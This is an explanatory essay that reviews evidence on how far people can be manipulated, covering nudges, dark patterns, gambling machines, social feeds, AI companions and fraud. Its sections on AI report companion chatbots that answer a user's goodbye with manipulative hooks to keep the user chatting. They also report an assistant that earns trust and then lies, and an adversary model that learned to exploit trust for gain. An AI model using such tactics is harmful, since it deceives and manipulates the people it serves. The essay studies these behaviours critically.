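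A default is what happens if a person does nothing. Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When they had to opt in, 42% agreed, and when they had to opt out, 82% did. The question was hypothetical, but defaults are thought to work better than most ways of steering choices. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) makes an exception for them. However, a manipulator has to control the form to set the default, and some people may accept it only because they never noticed there was a choice.

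Claims about social priming did much worse. They held that a passing word or picture changes people's later behaviour without their noticing the connection. In a famous 1996 experiment, students who had unscrambled sentences containing words about old age walked away more slowly. When Doyen and colleagues (2012) repeated it with automatic timing, the effect appeared only if they had led the experimenters to expect it. Many Labs also failed to find that a glimpse of the American flag made people more conservative, or that pictures of money made them more favourable to free markets.

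Subliminal advertising has an even weaker basis. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised a cinema's sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola by flashing messages too briefly for anyone to notice. He later admitted that he had too little data to support this. A hidden word can briefly speed up the recognition of a related word, but that is a much smaller effect than making someone buy a drink. Unnoticed cues that redirect behaviour would have been the most useful effects to a manipulator, but the evidence for them has not held up.

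### The dispute over nudges

Governments and companies have tried hundreds of nudges on real choices, so nudges are the broadest test of whether biases can be used to steer people. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. An effect of that size could raise a sign-up rate from 50% to about 67%.

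Publication bias can produce an average like that even when the true effect is very small. Suppose a nudge shifts behaviour by 0.1 standard deviations, and 100 research teams each test it on 100 people, nudging half of them. With so few people, the standard error of each team's estimate is about 0.2, so an estimate has to exceed roughly 0.39 to be statistically significant. About seven of the teams will get an estimate that high by chance. If journals print only those seven studies, the published average will be about 0.48, nearly five times the true effect, even though nobody has cheated. If they also print one in ten of the rest, the average will still be about 0.25.

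The bias is this large because the studies are small. If each team had tested 10,000 people, an estimate of 0.04 would have been enough for significance, almost every team would have reached that threshold, and the published average would have been about right.

Statisticians can look for traces of the missing studies, such as small studies reporting much larger effects than big ones, or a surplus of results that only just reach statistical significance. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maier, Bartoš and colleagues applied several corrections based on such signs to the data from Mertens and colleagues, giving most weight to the models that fitted best.

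| Type of nudge | Average before correction | Corrected average (95% interval) | Corrected, using only each study's most precise estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Structure of the choice, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.12) |

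For all nudges together, the data fitted an average effect of zero and an average effect above zero about equally well, so "no evidence" should not be read as evidence that nudges don't work. The evidence did count against an average effect for information and assistance, and it was inconclusive for changes to the structure of the choice.

The effects of nudges also vary a lot around the corrected average. Szaszi and colleagues got averages between −0.01 and 0.08 with three other corrections, but they stress that some nudges may work very well and that nobody can yet say which. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a critique on Replication Index, a blog about the credibility of research, challenges the correction models. These models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so if its centre is near zero, almost as many nudges must backfire as succeed. In the original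 data, 91% of the estimates are positive, and the models attribute the scarcity of backfiring nudges to researchers not publishing them. But the data would look much the same if most nudges did almost nothing, a few worked well and hardly any backfired.

This is a good objection to treating the average as the effect of every nudge. The blog's estimate of 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60, is less helpful because it averages only the positive results, which was bound to make it higher. The blog also shows that some of the large effects are odd. The largest, 3.08 standard deviations, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions. Everyone who cleared their plate got the same maximum score, so the scores varied very little and the standardised effect was very large. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. Serving people more food is also a doubtful example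 of exploiting a bias.

Researchers can avoid the argument over corrections by using a set of trials with none missing. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares every trial run by two of the largest American nudge units, the teams that test nudges for governments, with a sample of trials from academic journals. The academic trials raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the units' trials raised it by 1.4. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the difference. Differences between the nudges explain most of the rest.

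The units mostly tested reminders, simpler letters and messages about what other people do, and the comparison left out defaults. So 1.4 points is a fair estimate for small changes to a message, but probably too low for someone who can change the choice itself. A gain of that size is still 14,000 people in a million, which may be enough for a tax office. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses, including some on financial incentives, and also estimated a small average effect, 0.063 standard deviations after correction.

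Unlike most nudge units, a manipulator also faces the problem that people may not want what he is pushing. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, research has found that telling people about a nudge does not change how susceptible they are to it, but whether they already wanted the option does. A manipulator may therefore be able to use nudges openly, but they are likely to work least well on people who don't already want the option, who are the people he most needs to influence.

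### Dark patterns

Companies that control a screen can also use dark patterns, which are designs that knowingly confuse users, make it hard for them to express what they want, or manipulate them into doing something. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested these designs on a representative sample of American consumers. They told all participants that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, then varied what participants had to do to decline it.

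The control group could simply accept or decline. The mild version marked accepting as the recommended option and added extra steps to declining. The aggressive version also added screens that people could not skip immediately and a confusingly worded question. About 11% of the control group kept the plan, compared with 26% in the mild version and 42% in the aggressive one. These results correspond to persuasion rates of about 16% and 35%, far higher than a campaign contact achieves before a general election.

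Most of those people had probably not been persuaded of anything. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Luguri and Strahilevitz also found that the price of the plan made little difference, which we would expect if many people never weighed up the offer. *Dark Patterns* describes many of them as having signed up inadvertently. Participants believed their own money was at stake, though nobody was charged. In real life, some would have noticed the payment later and cancelled.

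Mild designs may be more profitable than aggressive ones. The aggressive designs made people angry and the mild ones did not, so a company could use mild designs to more than double its sign-ups without driving customers away. An early version of *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* also reports that less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild designs, so the average effect understates the effect on them.

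These results are the strongest evidence so far that biases and confusion can change a consequential choice. But they depend on controlling the screen and on catching people who aren't paying much attention. An AI that can only talk has neither advantage, though an AI shopping assistant that places the order might have both.

### Training a machine to exploit human choice

People designed all the techniques described so far. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) instead used a machine to search for weaknesses in how people choose.

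Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded people doing a simple task under normal conditions. They used the records to train a recurrent neural network, a model that keeps a running memory of what has happened, to predict each person's next choice. A second program, the adversary, played against this "learner model" many thousands of times and learned by trial and error which moves pushed it towards a chosen behaviour. The learner model took the place of human players because training the adversary directly on people would have been far too slow. The researchers then tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

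In the first task, people chose between two squares 100 times. After each choice, they saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary tried to make people choose one particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so it could not favour that square by giving it more rewards. It had to assign any rewards before each choice, and the person received whatever was assigned to the square they chose.

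The adversary learned to put rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one. If someone had settled on the left, it used up the rewards on the right, where they would go unseen. Some people tended to switch back if they tried the other square and got no reward, so it placed a reward there just after they left. The 157 people tested chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 50% for an even split.

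The learner model, trained on 484 other people, had chosen the target 76.4% of the time. Nearly a quarter of the adversary's advantage therefore disappeared when it was used on real people, perhaps because they differed from those the model was trained on. The adversary's tactics were also specific to humans, since it got a standard learning algorithm to choose the target only 55.2% of the time.

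In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the symbols. It moved more of the rare ones towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. This raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials. The adversary did not observe the individual it was playing against, so it was exploiting a weakness that people had in common.

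The third task was a ten-round investment game. Each round, the person received 20 units and could send some to a partner, played by the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the adversary decided how much to give back. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another version to make the two players' earnings equal, and it narrowed the gap, so the method can also serve a benign goal.

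Swindlers have long known to pay out early and stop later. The AI learned the same tactic from records of people playing against a random partner, without being given a concept of trust. That is impressive, but rediscovering a known tactic does not show that there are others humans haven't found.

### Whether the machine found anything people had missed

The task with the two squares came from an open competition, so it allows an unusually direct comparison of methods. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), Dan and Loewenstein invited researchers to submit methods for biasing people's choices under the same rules, with 100 choices and 25 rewards on each side. They wanted to test whether models of choice had become accurate enough to engineer behaviour.

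In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, the winners, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), based their algorithm on a hunch that people like regularity, without training it. It rewarded every second choice of the target square, then every third, then every fourth, so that people could discover a pattern and follow it as it changed. If people tried the other square, the pattern stopped until they came back. The two versions entered averaged 69.8%, better than every other entry and almost the same as the trained adversary.

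So a good psychological idea, written by hand into a program, did as well as the machine's search. The comparison is imperfect because the two were tested on different people at different times. If individuals varied as much in one experiment as in the other, the results would be compatible with a true difference of about three points in either direction. Both methods needed a computer to follow each person's choices and respond at once. A human working unaided would probably do worse, but the computer's advantage would come as much from constant record-keeping as from new insight into people.

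Neither result is an upper limit. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues made several arbitrary decisions when designing their algorithm and think a better version could steer choices further. A machine could also start from their idea and search for improvements. But there is no evidence yet that choices on this task can be steered further than a clever human designer could manage.

A later experiment, *Learning to Lie* (2025), is more favourable to machine learning. Teams of people answered trivia questions with the help of an AI assistant that was honest for ten rounds and then tried to lower their score for fifteen. One version chose its lies using a model of trust adapted from psychology, and another used a model learned from data. The learned version lowered scores significantly more, and the psychological version's effect could have been due to chance. However, there were only 25 teams, and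 a better psychological theory might have closed the gap, as it did in the squares experiment. *When AI Persuades* (2026) applies this kind of attack to language. Its adversary changes only the explanation the AI gives for a wrong answer, to keep people trusting the AI.

It is also debatable how irrational people were in the task with the squares. They were looking for rewards, and the target did give them more rewards in the choices they made, because the program hid the rewards on the other side. Someone who learns sensibly from rigged evidence will reach the wrong conclusion. Rigging the evidence is closer to cherry-picking facts than to exploiting a flaw in reasoning, and it requires control over what the person sees. A persuader doesn't have that control if the person can ask somebody else.

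The stakes were tiny, too. Dezfouli and colleagues paid people 40 cents for taking part, plus a cent for each reward. In the competition, people who resisted the winning algorithm and divided their choices fairly evenly found about 28 rewards, while the rest found 24.6. Falling for it therefore cost about three cents, and few people would bother to investigate the other square for that.

A manipulator would need similar data to apply the method elsewhere. The learner model for the squares drew on about 48,000 choices, each with an immediate and unambiguous result. A shopping site or a game can collect that many in minutes, so a trained adversary is most likely to find something new in small, repeated online choices. Similar data on mortgages would be harder to collect, because people take out only a few in their lives and it may be years before anyone knows whether they chose badly.

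## How attention and emotion are captured

A machine can gather plenty of data on small, repeated online choices, such as whether to watch one more video or place one more bet. Casinos and app makers have worked on such choices for years and are good at holding people's attention. Holding attention is different from changing moods or beliefs, and someone who is good at one of these may be poor at the others. A film, for example, can hold people's attention and make them cry without changing how they vote. Gausen nonetheless counts all three as influence in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about work at the UK's AI Security Institute.

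### Gambling machines

Slot machines hold attention with variable rewards, which arrive at unpredictable intervals. If a machine paid out on every tenth spin, players would know something was wrong as soon as it missed a payout. When payouts are random, a long run of losses looks just like the runs that came before earlier wins, so there is never an obvious moment to stop. In 2015, slot machines brought in about 71% of casino revenue in Atlantic City. Video game developers also use variable rewards to keep people playing, according to *Response to the Regulation of Video Games*.

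Many machines also produce near misses, which are losses that look almost like wins, such as two cherries and a lemon. A near miss doesn't help predict the next spin. Manufacturers can weight the reels to stop just beside a jackpot symbol more often than they would by chance. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 51 studies and found that near misses were more arousing and frustrating than ordinary losses, and made players more eager to continue. Ten of the 11 studies that measured skin conductance, a standard sign of arousal, found large responses.

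People who feel keener to play don't necessarily play for longer. The psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses keep people gambling, and the idea is still common, but Pisklak, Yong and Spetch found the evidence inconsistent in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (2019). In one much-cited experiment, people who kept seeing near misses played for longer after the wins had stopped. But earlier in that experiment a near miss had come just before every win, so the players had good reason to expect another win. In a second experiment, people who had seen near misses on 30% of spins went on for about 10 more spins, compared with 6 or 7 for those who had seen them more or less often. The numbers varied so much within each group that a few very persistent players could have produced the difference. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* (2026) still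 cites the 30% figure as a reason to think near misses prolong play. Pisklak and colleagues ran their own tests on pigeons and people, and found no effect on how long either kept playing.

More recent experiments with an online slot machine give Skinner more support. In *The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling*, Palmer, Ferrari and Clark (2024) found that people spun again sooner and bet more after a near miss than after an ordinary loss. Those results concern the next spin, not how long people keep playing. When Stange and Dixon (2020) repeated *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, a study of scratch cards, near misses strengthened the urge to gamble but did not lead people to buy more cards. Near misses clearly affect how people feel, and probably how they place the next bet, but the evidence that they keep people gambling is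 weak.

Some machines also mislead players about money. A player who bets 75 credits and gets 30 back has lost 45, but the machine still produces the lights and sounds of a win. Barton and colleagues found that people who experienced more of these "losses disguised as wins" tended to overestimate how much they were winning. Here a device for holding attention does change a belief, but the belief is about the game itself.

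### Unwanted time on social media

People may spend hours on an app because they like it, so the time they spend doesn't show that it has captured them. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) tried to separate the time people want to spend from the time they would rather not. Economists treat addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using something now makes you use it more later, and poor self-control, where you plan to cut down and then fail to.

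In the 2020 experiment, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. To measure habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the group was still spending 12 minutes a day less on social media than the control group. To measure self-control, the researchers let a random group set daily time limits that locked them out of their apps. 89% used the limits without being paid to, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day. They would also have paid $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three more weeks, which people with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

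Allcott and colleagues used these results in an economic model to estimate that people would use social media 31% less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. Poor self-control added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. In their original paper, Allcott and colleagues also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to how habits form.

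The 31% estimate depends on the model's assumptions and on who volunteered, although reweighting the sample to resemble the American population made it larger. The data also predate much of the growth of short videos, which may be harder to stop watching. The estimate doesn't measure how much the companies' designs contribute. People in the same survey also reported self-control problems with exercise and saving for retirement, which aren't designed to be tempting.

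Taking up this much of people's time seems to have little effect on their mood. The group paid to cut down their use reported wellbeing 0.09 standard deviations higher than the control group, mostly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety didn't change significantly. The reduction lasted only a few weeks, so the result doesn't rule out larger effects from years of use.

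### Emotion and politics in the feed

In January 2012, Facebook tested whether it could change people's moods by changing what they saw, in an experiment on 689,003 users. For a week, it withheld some of the positive or negative posts from the feeds of randomly chosen users. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations. The users had not knowingly agreed to take part, and the journal later published an *Editorial Expression of Concern* about consent and the chance to opt out.

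An effect that small is detectable only because the sample was enormous, and it may not be an effect on mood. People who read gloomier posts might write in a gloomier tone to fit in. But the treatment was mild, since it only hid some posts that friends had written, and for just a week. The result is better evidence of what filtering a feed does than of how much a determined manipulator could affect someone's emotions.

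For three months around the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms, so the usual algorithm was good at holding attention. But their political attitudes, including their hostility towards the other party, did not detectably change.

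Ranking posts by their political hostility has more effect on feelings. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 campaign. A browser extension used a language model to identify posts expressing contempt for the other party or for democratic norms, and moved them up or down the feed. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder. Ten minutes of deep canvassing in Miami changed feelings about five times as much, although towards a group many voters had thought less about.

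One experiment did find that an ordinary feed algorithm changed opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who moved to the algorithmic feed used X more and became more conservative on some current issues, but no more hostile to the other party. Moving people off the algorithm did not reverse the change, perhaps because they had already followed new accounts while using it. The effect seems to have come from what the algorithm showed people, so a feed that held their attention equally well with non-political content might not change their politics.

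### Supernormal stimuli

Feeds and slot machines still use fairly ordinary things, such as friends' posts and pictures of fruit. Research on animal behavior suggests that a purpose-built stimulus might have a much stronger effect. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that some animals respond more strongly to an artificial object than to the real thing it resembles. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a red spot on the parent's bill, but they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Oystercatchers will try to sit on an egg far too large for them to have laid.

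Natural selection can only shape an animal's response to things its ancestors met. Suppose that among the objects near a gull's nest, the redder and thinner ones are more likely to be a parent's bill. A chick that pecks harder at redder and thinner things will be fed. No gull has ever had a bill like a striped rod, so no chick has ever gone hungry for overreacting to one, and the response can keep getting stronger for objects well beyond the range of real bills. The response still peaks somewhere, but the peak doesn't have to be at something the chick's ancestors met.

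If human responses to charm or flattery work in the same way, something may be able to charm us far more than any person who ever lived. This is a real reason to think manipulation could go further than it has, but it doesn't tell us how far outside the normal range the response peaks, or how much stronger it would be there. The gull chick also only did more of what it was already going to do, which was peck. A stimulus that makes people want more company or more sugar wouldn't necessarily make them change their religion.

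### Images and sentences made to drive the brain

Neuroscientists have used AI to look for such peaks. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) recorded neural activity in monkeys' V4, an area in the middle of the visual system. They built a neural network that predicted how the recorded sites would respond to any picture, then used it to generate pictures meant to make a chosen site respond as strongly as possible. The results looked like abstract textures. The sites typically responded about 40% more strongly to them than to the best of the natural images the researchers had tried.

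Something similar works for language in people. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, used a model of brain responses to choose sentences from a huge collection. They tested the sentences on people whose data had not been used to build the model. Sentences chosen to excite the brain's language areas produced a response about 86% stronger than ordinary sentences did, and those chosen to quieten them produced one about 98% weaker. That is a lot of control over brain activity, but it isn't persuasion. The exciting sentences tended to be odd in grammar or meaning, so they probably took the language areas more work to process, and people had no reason to believe them more.

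Small changes to an image can also alter what people see. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) altered photographs very slightly to make a computer vision system mistake them for something else. They showed people two altered versions of a photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the one altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance. In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used better models and somewhat larger alterations, and could often make people report a different object altogether.

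These experiments are good evidence that a machine with an accurate model can find stimuli stronger than any in a large natural sample, but they are still far from controlling behaviour. Like the trained adversary in the task with two squares, they depended on quick, plentiful feedback, which decisions about whom to trust rarely provide. Someone who mistakes a dog for a cat can also look again. Using this method to change beliefs would require a comparable model of how a particular person's beliefs respond to any possible message, and no such model exists.

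### AI companions

AI companions are chatbots sold as friends or partners, so their makers have a reason to capture both attention and emotion. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 brief chats per app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

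De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies on 1,161 people who had just spent 15 minutes with a chatbot and sent it a goodbye message. In a separate experiment, people read the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent them.

| Chatbot's reply to a goodbye | Time stayed afterwards | Further messages | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
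| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| There is one more thing it wants to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it exists only for them | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer. The promise of one more thing worked by making people curious, and the other replies worked partly by making them angry enough to answer back. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of those who kept chatting, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. Begging users to stay or pretending to grab them would probably drive users away. The promise of one more thing worked best and provoked no detectable backlash, so a company would have the most reason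 to use it.

The gain was still only about 80 seconds, and the researchers had paid the participants to chat and told them they could stay as long as they liked. In another experiment, the curiosity hook worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so it didn't depend on a relationship.

The best evidence on longer contact is a four-week trial by the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, which Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the same language model and asked them to talk to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The versions differed in how much they behaved as if they wanted a relationship with the user. The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a pattern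 of numbers that they either added to the model's internal activity in varying amounts or subtracted from it. Adding the vector made the model joke, express emotion, claim experiences of its own and show an interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and partly because they had come to like the cold ones more. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

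Attachment, by contrast, increased. It was measured mainly by how sad people felt when conversations ended, which averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. This sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. People who had used the warm versions also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. Meanwhile, people came to feel less understood by the AI. Kirk and colleagues compare this to how people can keep wanting something, such as a drug, while liking it less and less.

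That comparison may be too strong. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the AI, and sadness rose with the cold versions too. Some of it may have been regret that a routine was ending. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies that found people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but did not find enough evidence to call these bonds true attachment or addiction.

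The average again doesn't show how the most susceptible people respond. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more over the month while liking it less. Combining relationship-seeking models with personal conversations added about one person in every 11 to this group. Outside the trial, *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes how some users of companion apps grieve when an update changes their companion's personality. This suggests that a minority form much stronger bonds than four weeks of short chats produced.

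Talking to a warm version improved people's mood slightly more than talking to a cold one, but the benefit faded over the month. There was no effect on emotional health or loneliness. People who discussed personal matters ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

The trial also tests the idea of supernormal stimuli more directly than experiments on gulls can. Enjoyment and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and people reacted against the most extreme version, so warmth didn't work like redness, which has a stronger effect the more there is of it. The typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that peak. More of the same kind of warmth would therefore increase enjoyment and attachment only a little, at least for the average person. A different mixture of traits, or one fitted to each individual, might have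 a higher peak, but the trial didn't test this.

### Whether attachment gives leverage over beliefs

People who are attached to an AI will spend more time with it, and may also believe more of what it tells them. Gausen suggests that an AI could use its rapport with people to persuade them more effectively. Friends and partners can influence each other this way, but there is little evidence so far that rapport makes chatbots much more persuasive.

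The trial by Kirk and colleagues did find one change in belief. After a month with a relationship-seeking model, people were 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious, while a single conversation had no such effect. Attachment to the model might have made people easier to persuade. But these models also expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences, and a month of hearing this might have led someone who felt no attachment to the same conclusion.

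A warm manner can make an AI less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people read experts' advice on a made-up flood barrier and then talked to an AI that argued against it. For some of them, the AI praised their questions and used emojis. This warmth on its own made the AI less persuasive and had no detectable effect on whether people changed their decision. The study tested only a friendly manner in a single conversation, so it doesn't show how emotional attachment to an AI would affect persuasion.

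A longer experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), addresses the question more directly. It gave 3,160 American voters an AI assistant for everyday use. After four weeks of getting used to it, some of them spent eight weeks with a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. In the final survey, other participants had one conversation with a separate chatbot they had no history with, which argued openly. It moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the assistant people had used for three months.

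Much of the difference arose because the assistant had surprisingly few chances to persuade people. Participants were having at least ten conversations a week, but 40% of those with the persuasive assistant never saw it mention basic income. Even if we assume that it had no effect on them, the effect on the rest was only about 0.06 standard deviations.

But Velez and colleagues didn't set out to create attachment. Trust in the assistant rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks, and most people presumably saw it as a useful tool. The assistant was also hinting, while the chatbot in the survey made a full case, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a relationship from that of a direct argument. A proper test would randomly assign people to a warm or a cold AI for several months, then have both AIs make the same argument about something other than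 AI. For now, there is much better evidence that chatbots can use attachment to keep people spending time with them than that they can use it to change what people believe.

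## Influence at its strongest in fraud, cults and obedience experiments

People have sent their life savings to someone they never met, and volunteers in a laboratory have given a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. Such cases set a lower bound on how far people can be influenced. They are easy to misread because accounts of famous cases usually cover only the people who gave in, not everyone else the persuader tried, and because most cases involved more than words.

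| Case | People approached | How many yielded | Time | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance and investment fraud, United States, 2025 | Unknown, probably many millions | About 96,000 complaints to the FBI | Often weeks or months | False identities, fake trading sites |
| Milgram's first obedience experiment | 40 paid volunteers | 26 gave the highest shock | Under an hour | An authority in the room |
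| Asch's conformity experiments | 123 students | 37% of answers followed the group | Under an hour | A unanimous group |
| Unification Church workshops, London, 1979 | About 1,000 who had agreed to come | 8% joined for over a week, under 4% stayed two years | Days to weeks | Constant company of members |
| American prisoners in the Korean War | About 4,400 survivors | 21 refused to go home | Up to three years | Captivity, hunger, threats |

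### Fraud

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, lists 72,984 complaints of investment fraud, with losses of $8.65 billion, and 23,159 complaints of romance and similar confidence fraud, with losses of $929 million. The average loss was about $118,500 per investment complaint and $40,000 per romance complaint.

A few very large losses raise these averages. The FTC (2026), the American consumer protection agency, puts the loss from romance scams at $2,020 per person, which is probably a median. An FTC official told Congress that the growth in reported fraud since 2020 came largely from more people losing at least $100,000, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*.

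Nobody knows how many people the fraudsters approached. About four in five of the roughly one million people who reported an impostor scam to the FTC in 2025 had lost nothing (Quartz, 2026). But most people who see through a scam delete the message without reporting it, and many victims never report it. The FTC estimates that fraud of all kinds may have cost Americans as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, while reported losses for 2025 came to $15.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

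The FBI receives about one romance fraud complaint a year for every 15,000 Americans, and one investment fraud complaint for every 5,000. Even if the true rates are ten times higher, only a small minority of Americans fall for these frauds in any one year.

A minority that small barely changes an average, so an average effect near zero is no evidence that a fraudster would find few victims. Suppose one person in 10,000 would do whatever a persuader wanted, and nobody else would respond. If that person moved the full length of a 100-point scale, the average effect would be 0.01 points. An experiment with 3,160 participants, the size of the one that gave voters a quietly persuasive assistant, would include no such person nearly three times in four. But a persuader who contacted 10 million people would find 1,000 victims. If their losses matched the FBI's average for investment fraud, they would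 lose nearly $120 million in total.

The hard part for the fraudster is finding those 1,000 people among the 10 million. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argued that this is why some scams are crude. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but corresponding with those who reply takes time, which is wasted on anyone who plays along and later backs out. An absurd story about a West African fortune puts off nearly everyone who would later have become suspicious, so the few who still reply tend to be the most credulous.

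Herley's model shows when a scammer needs such a filter. Let *d* be the share of people who would pay, *G* the net gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of pursuing someone who doesn't pay. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

d > C ÷ (G + C)

If one person in 100 would pay, a scammer who targets everyone profits only if each success brings in more than 99 times the cost of a failure. Otherwise the scammer must choose targets, which gets harder very quickly as victims become rarer. In one of Herley's examples, 2,000 people in a population of 200 million would pay, and each is worth 100 times the cost of an attempt. Given two people, the scammer can pick the likelier victim 90% of the time. Even so, the most profitable strategy reaches only 80 of the 2,000. The scammer leaves the other 1,920 alone because finding them would cost more than they would pay.

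Herley's argument about crude emails is plausible but untested. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley looked at which emails scammers send but had no data on which succeed, so the crude ones may just be the work of beginners.

There is better evidence that romance scammers select their targets. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors whom criminal syndicates had forced to do the work. The interviewees described dropping people early if they had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts. The people who lose their savings have therefore been screened several times, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how anyone else would respond to the same messages.

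Fraudsters use faked results as well as words to persuade their victims. According to the FBI, victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud see fake profits on a fake trading site, which encourages them to invest more. They are learning from rigged evidence, like the players in the task with two squares.

### Obedience and conformity

Laboratory experiments have the opposite strengths. Researchers know exactly how many people they tried, and a large share of them gave in.

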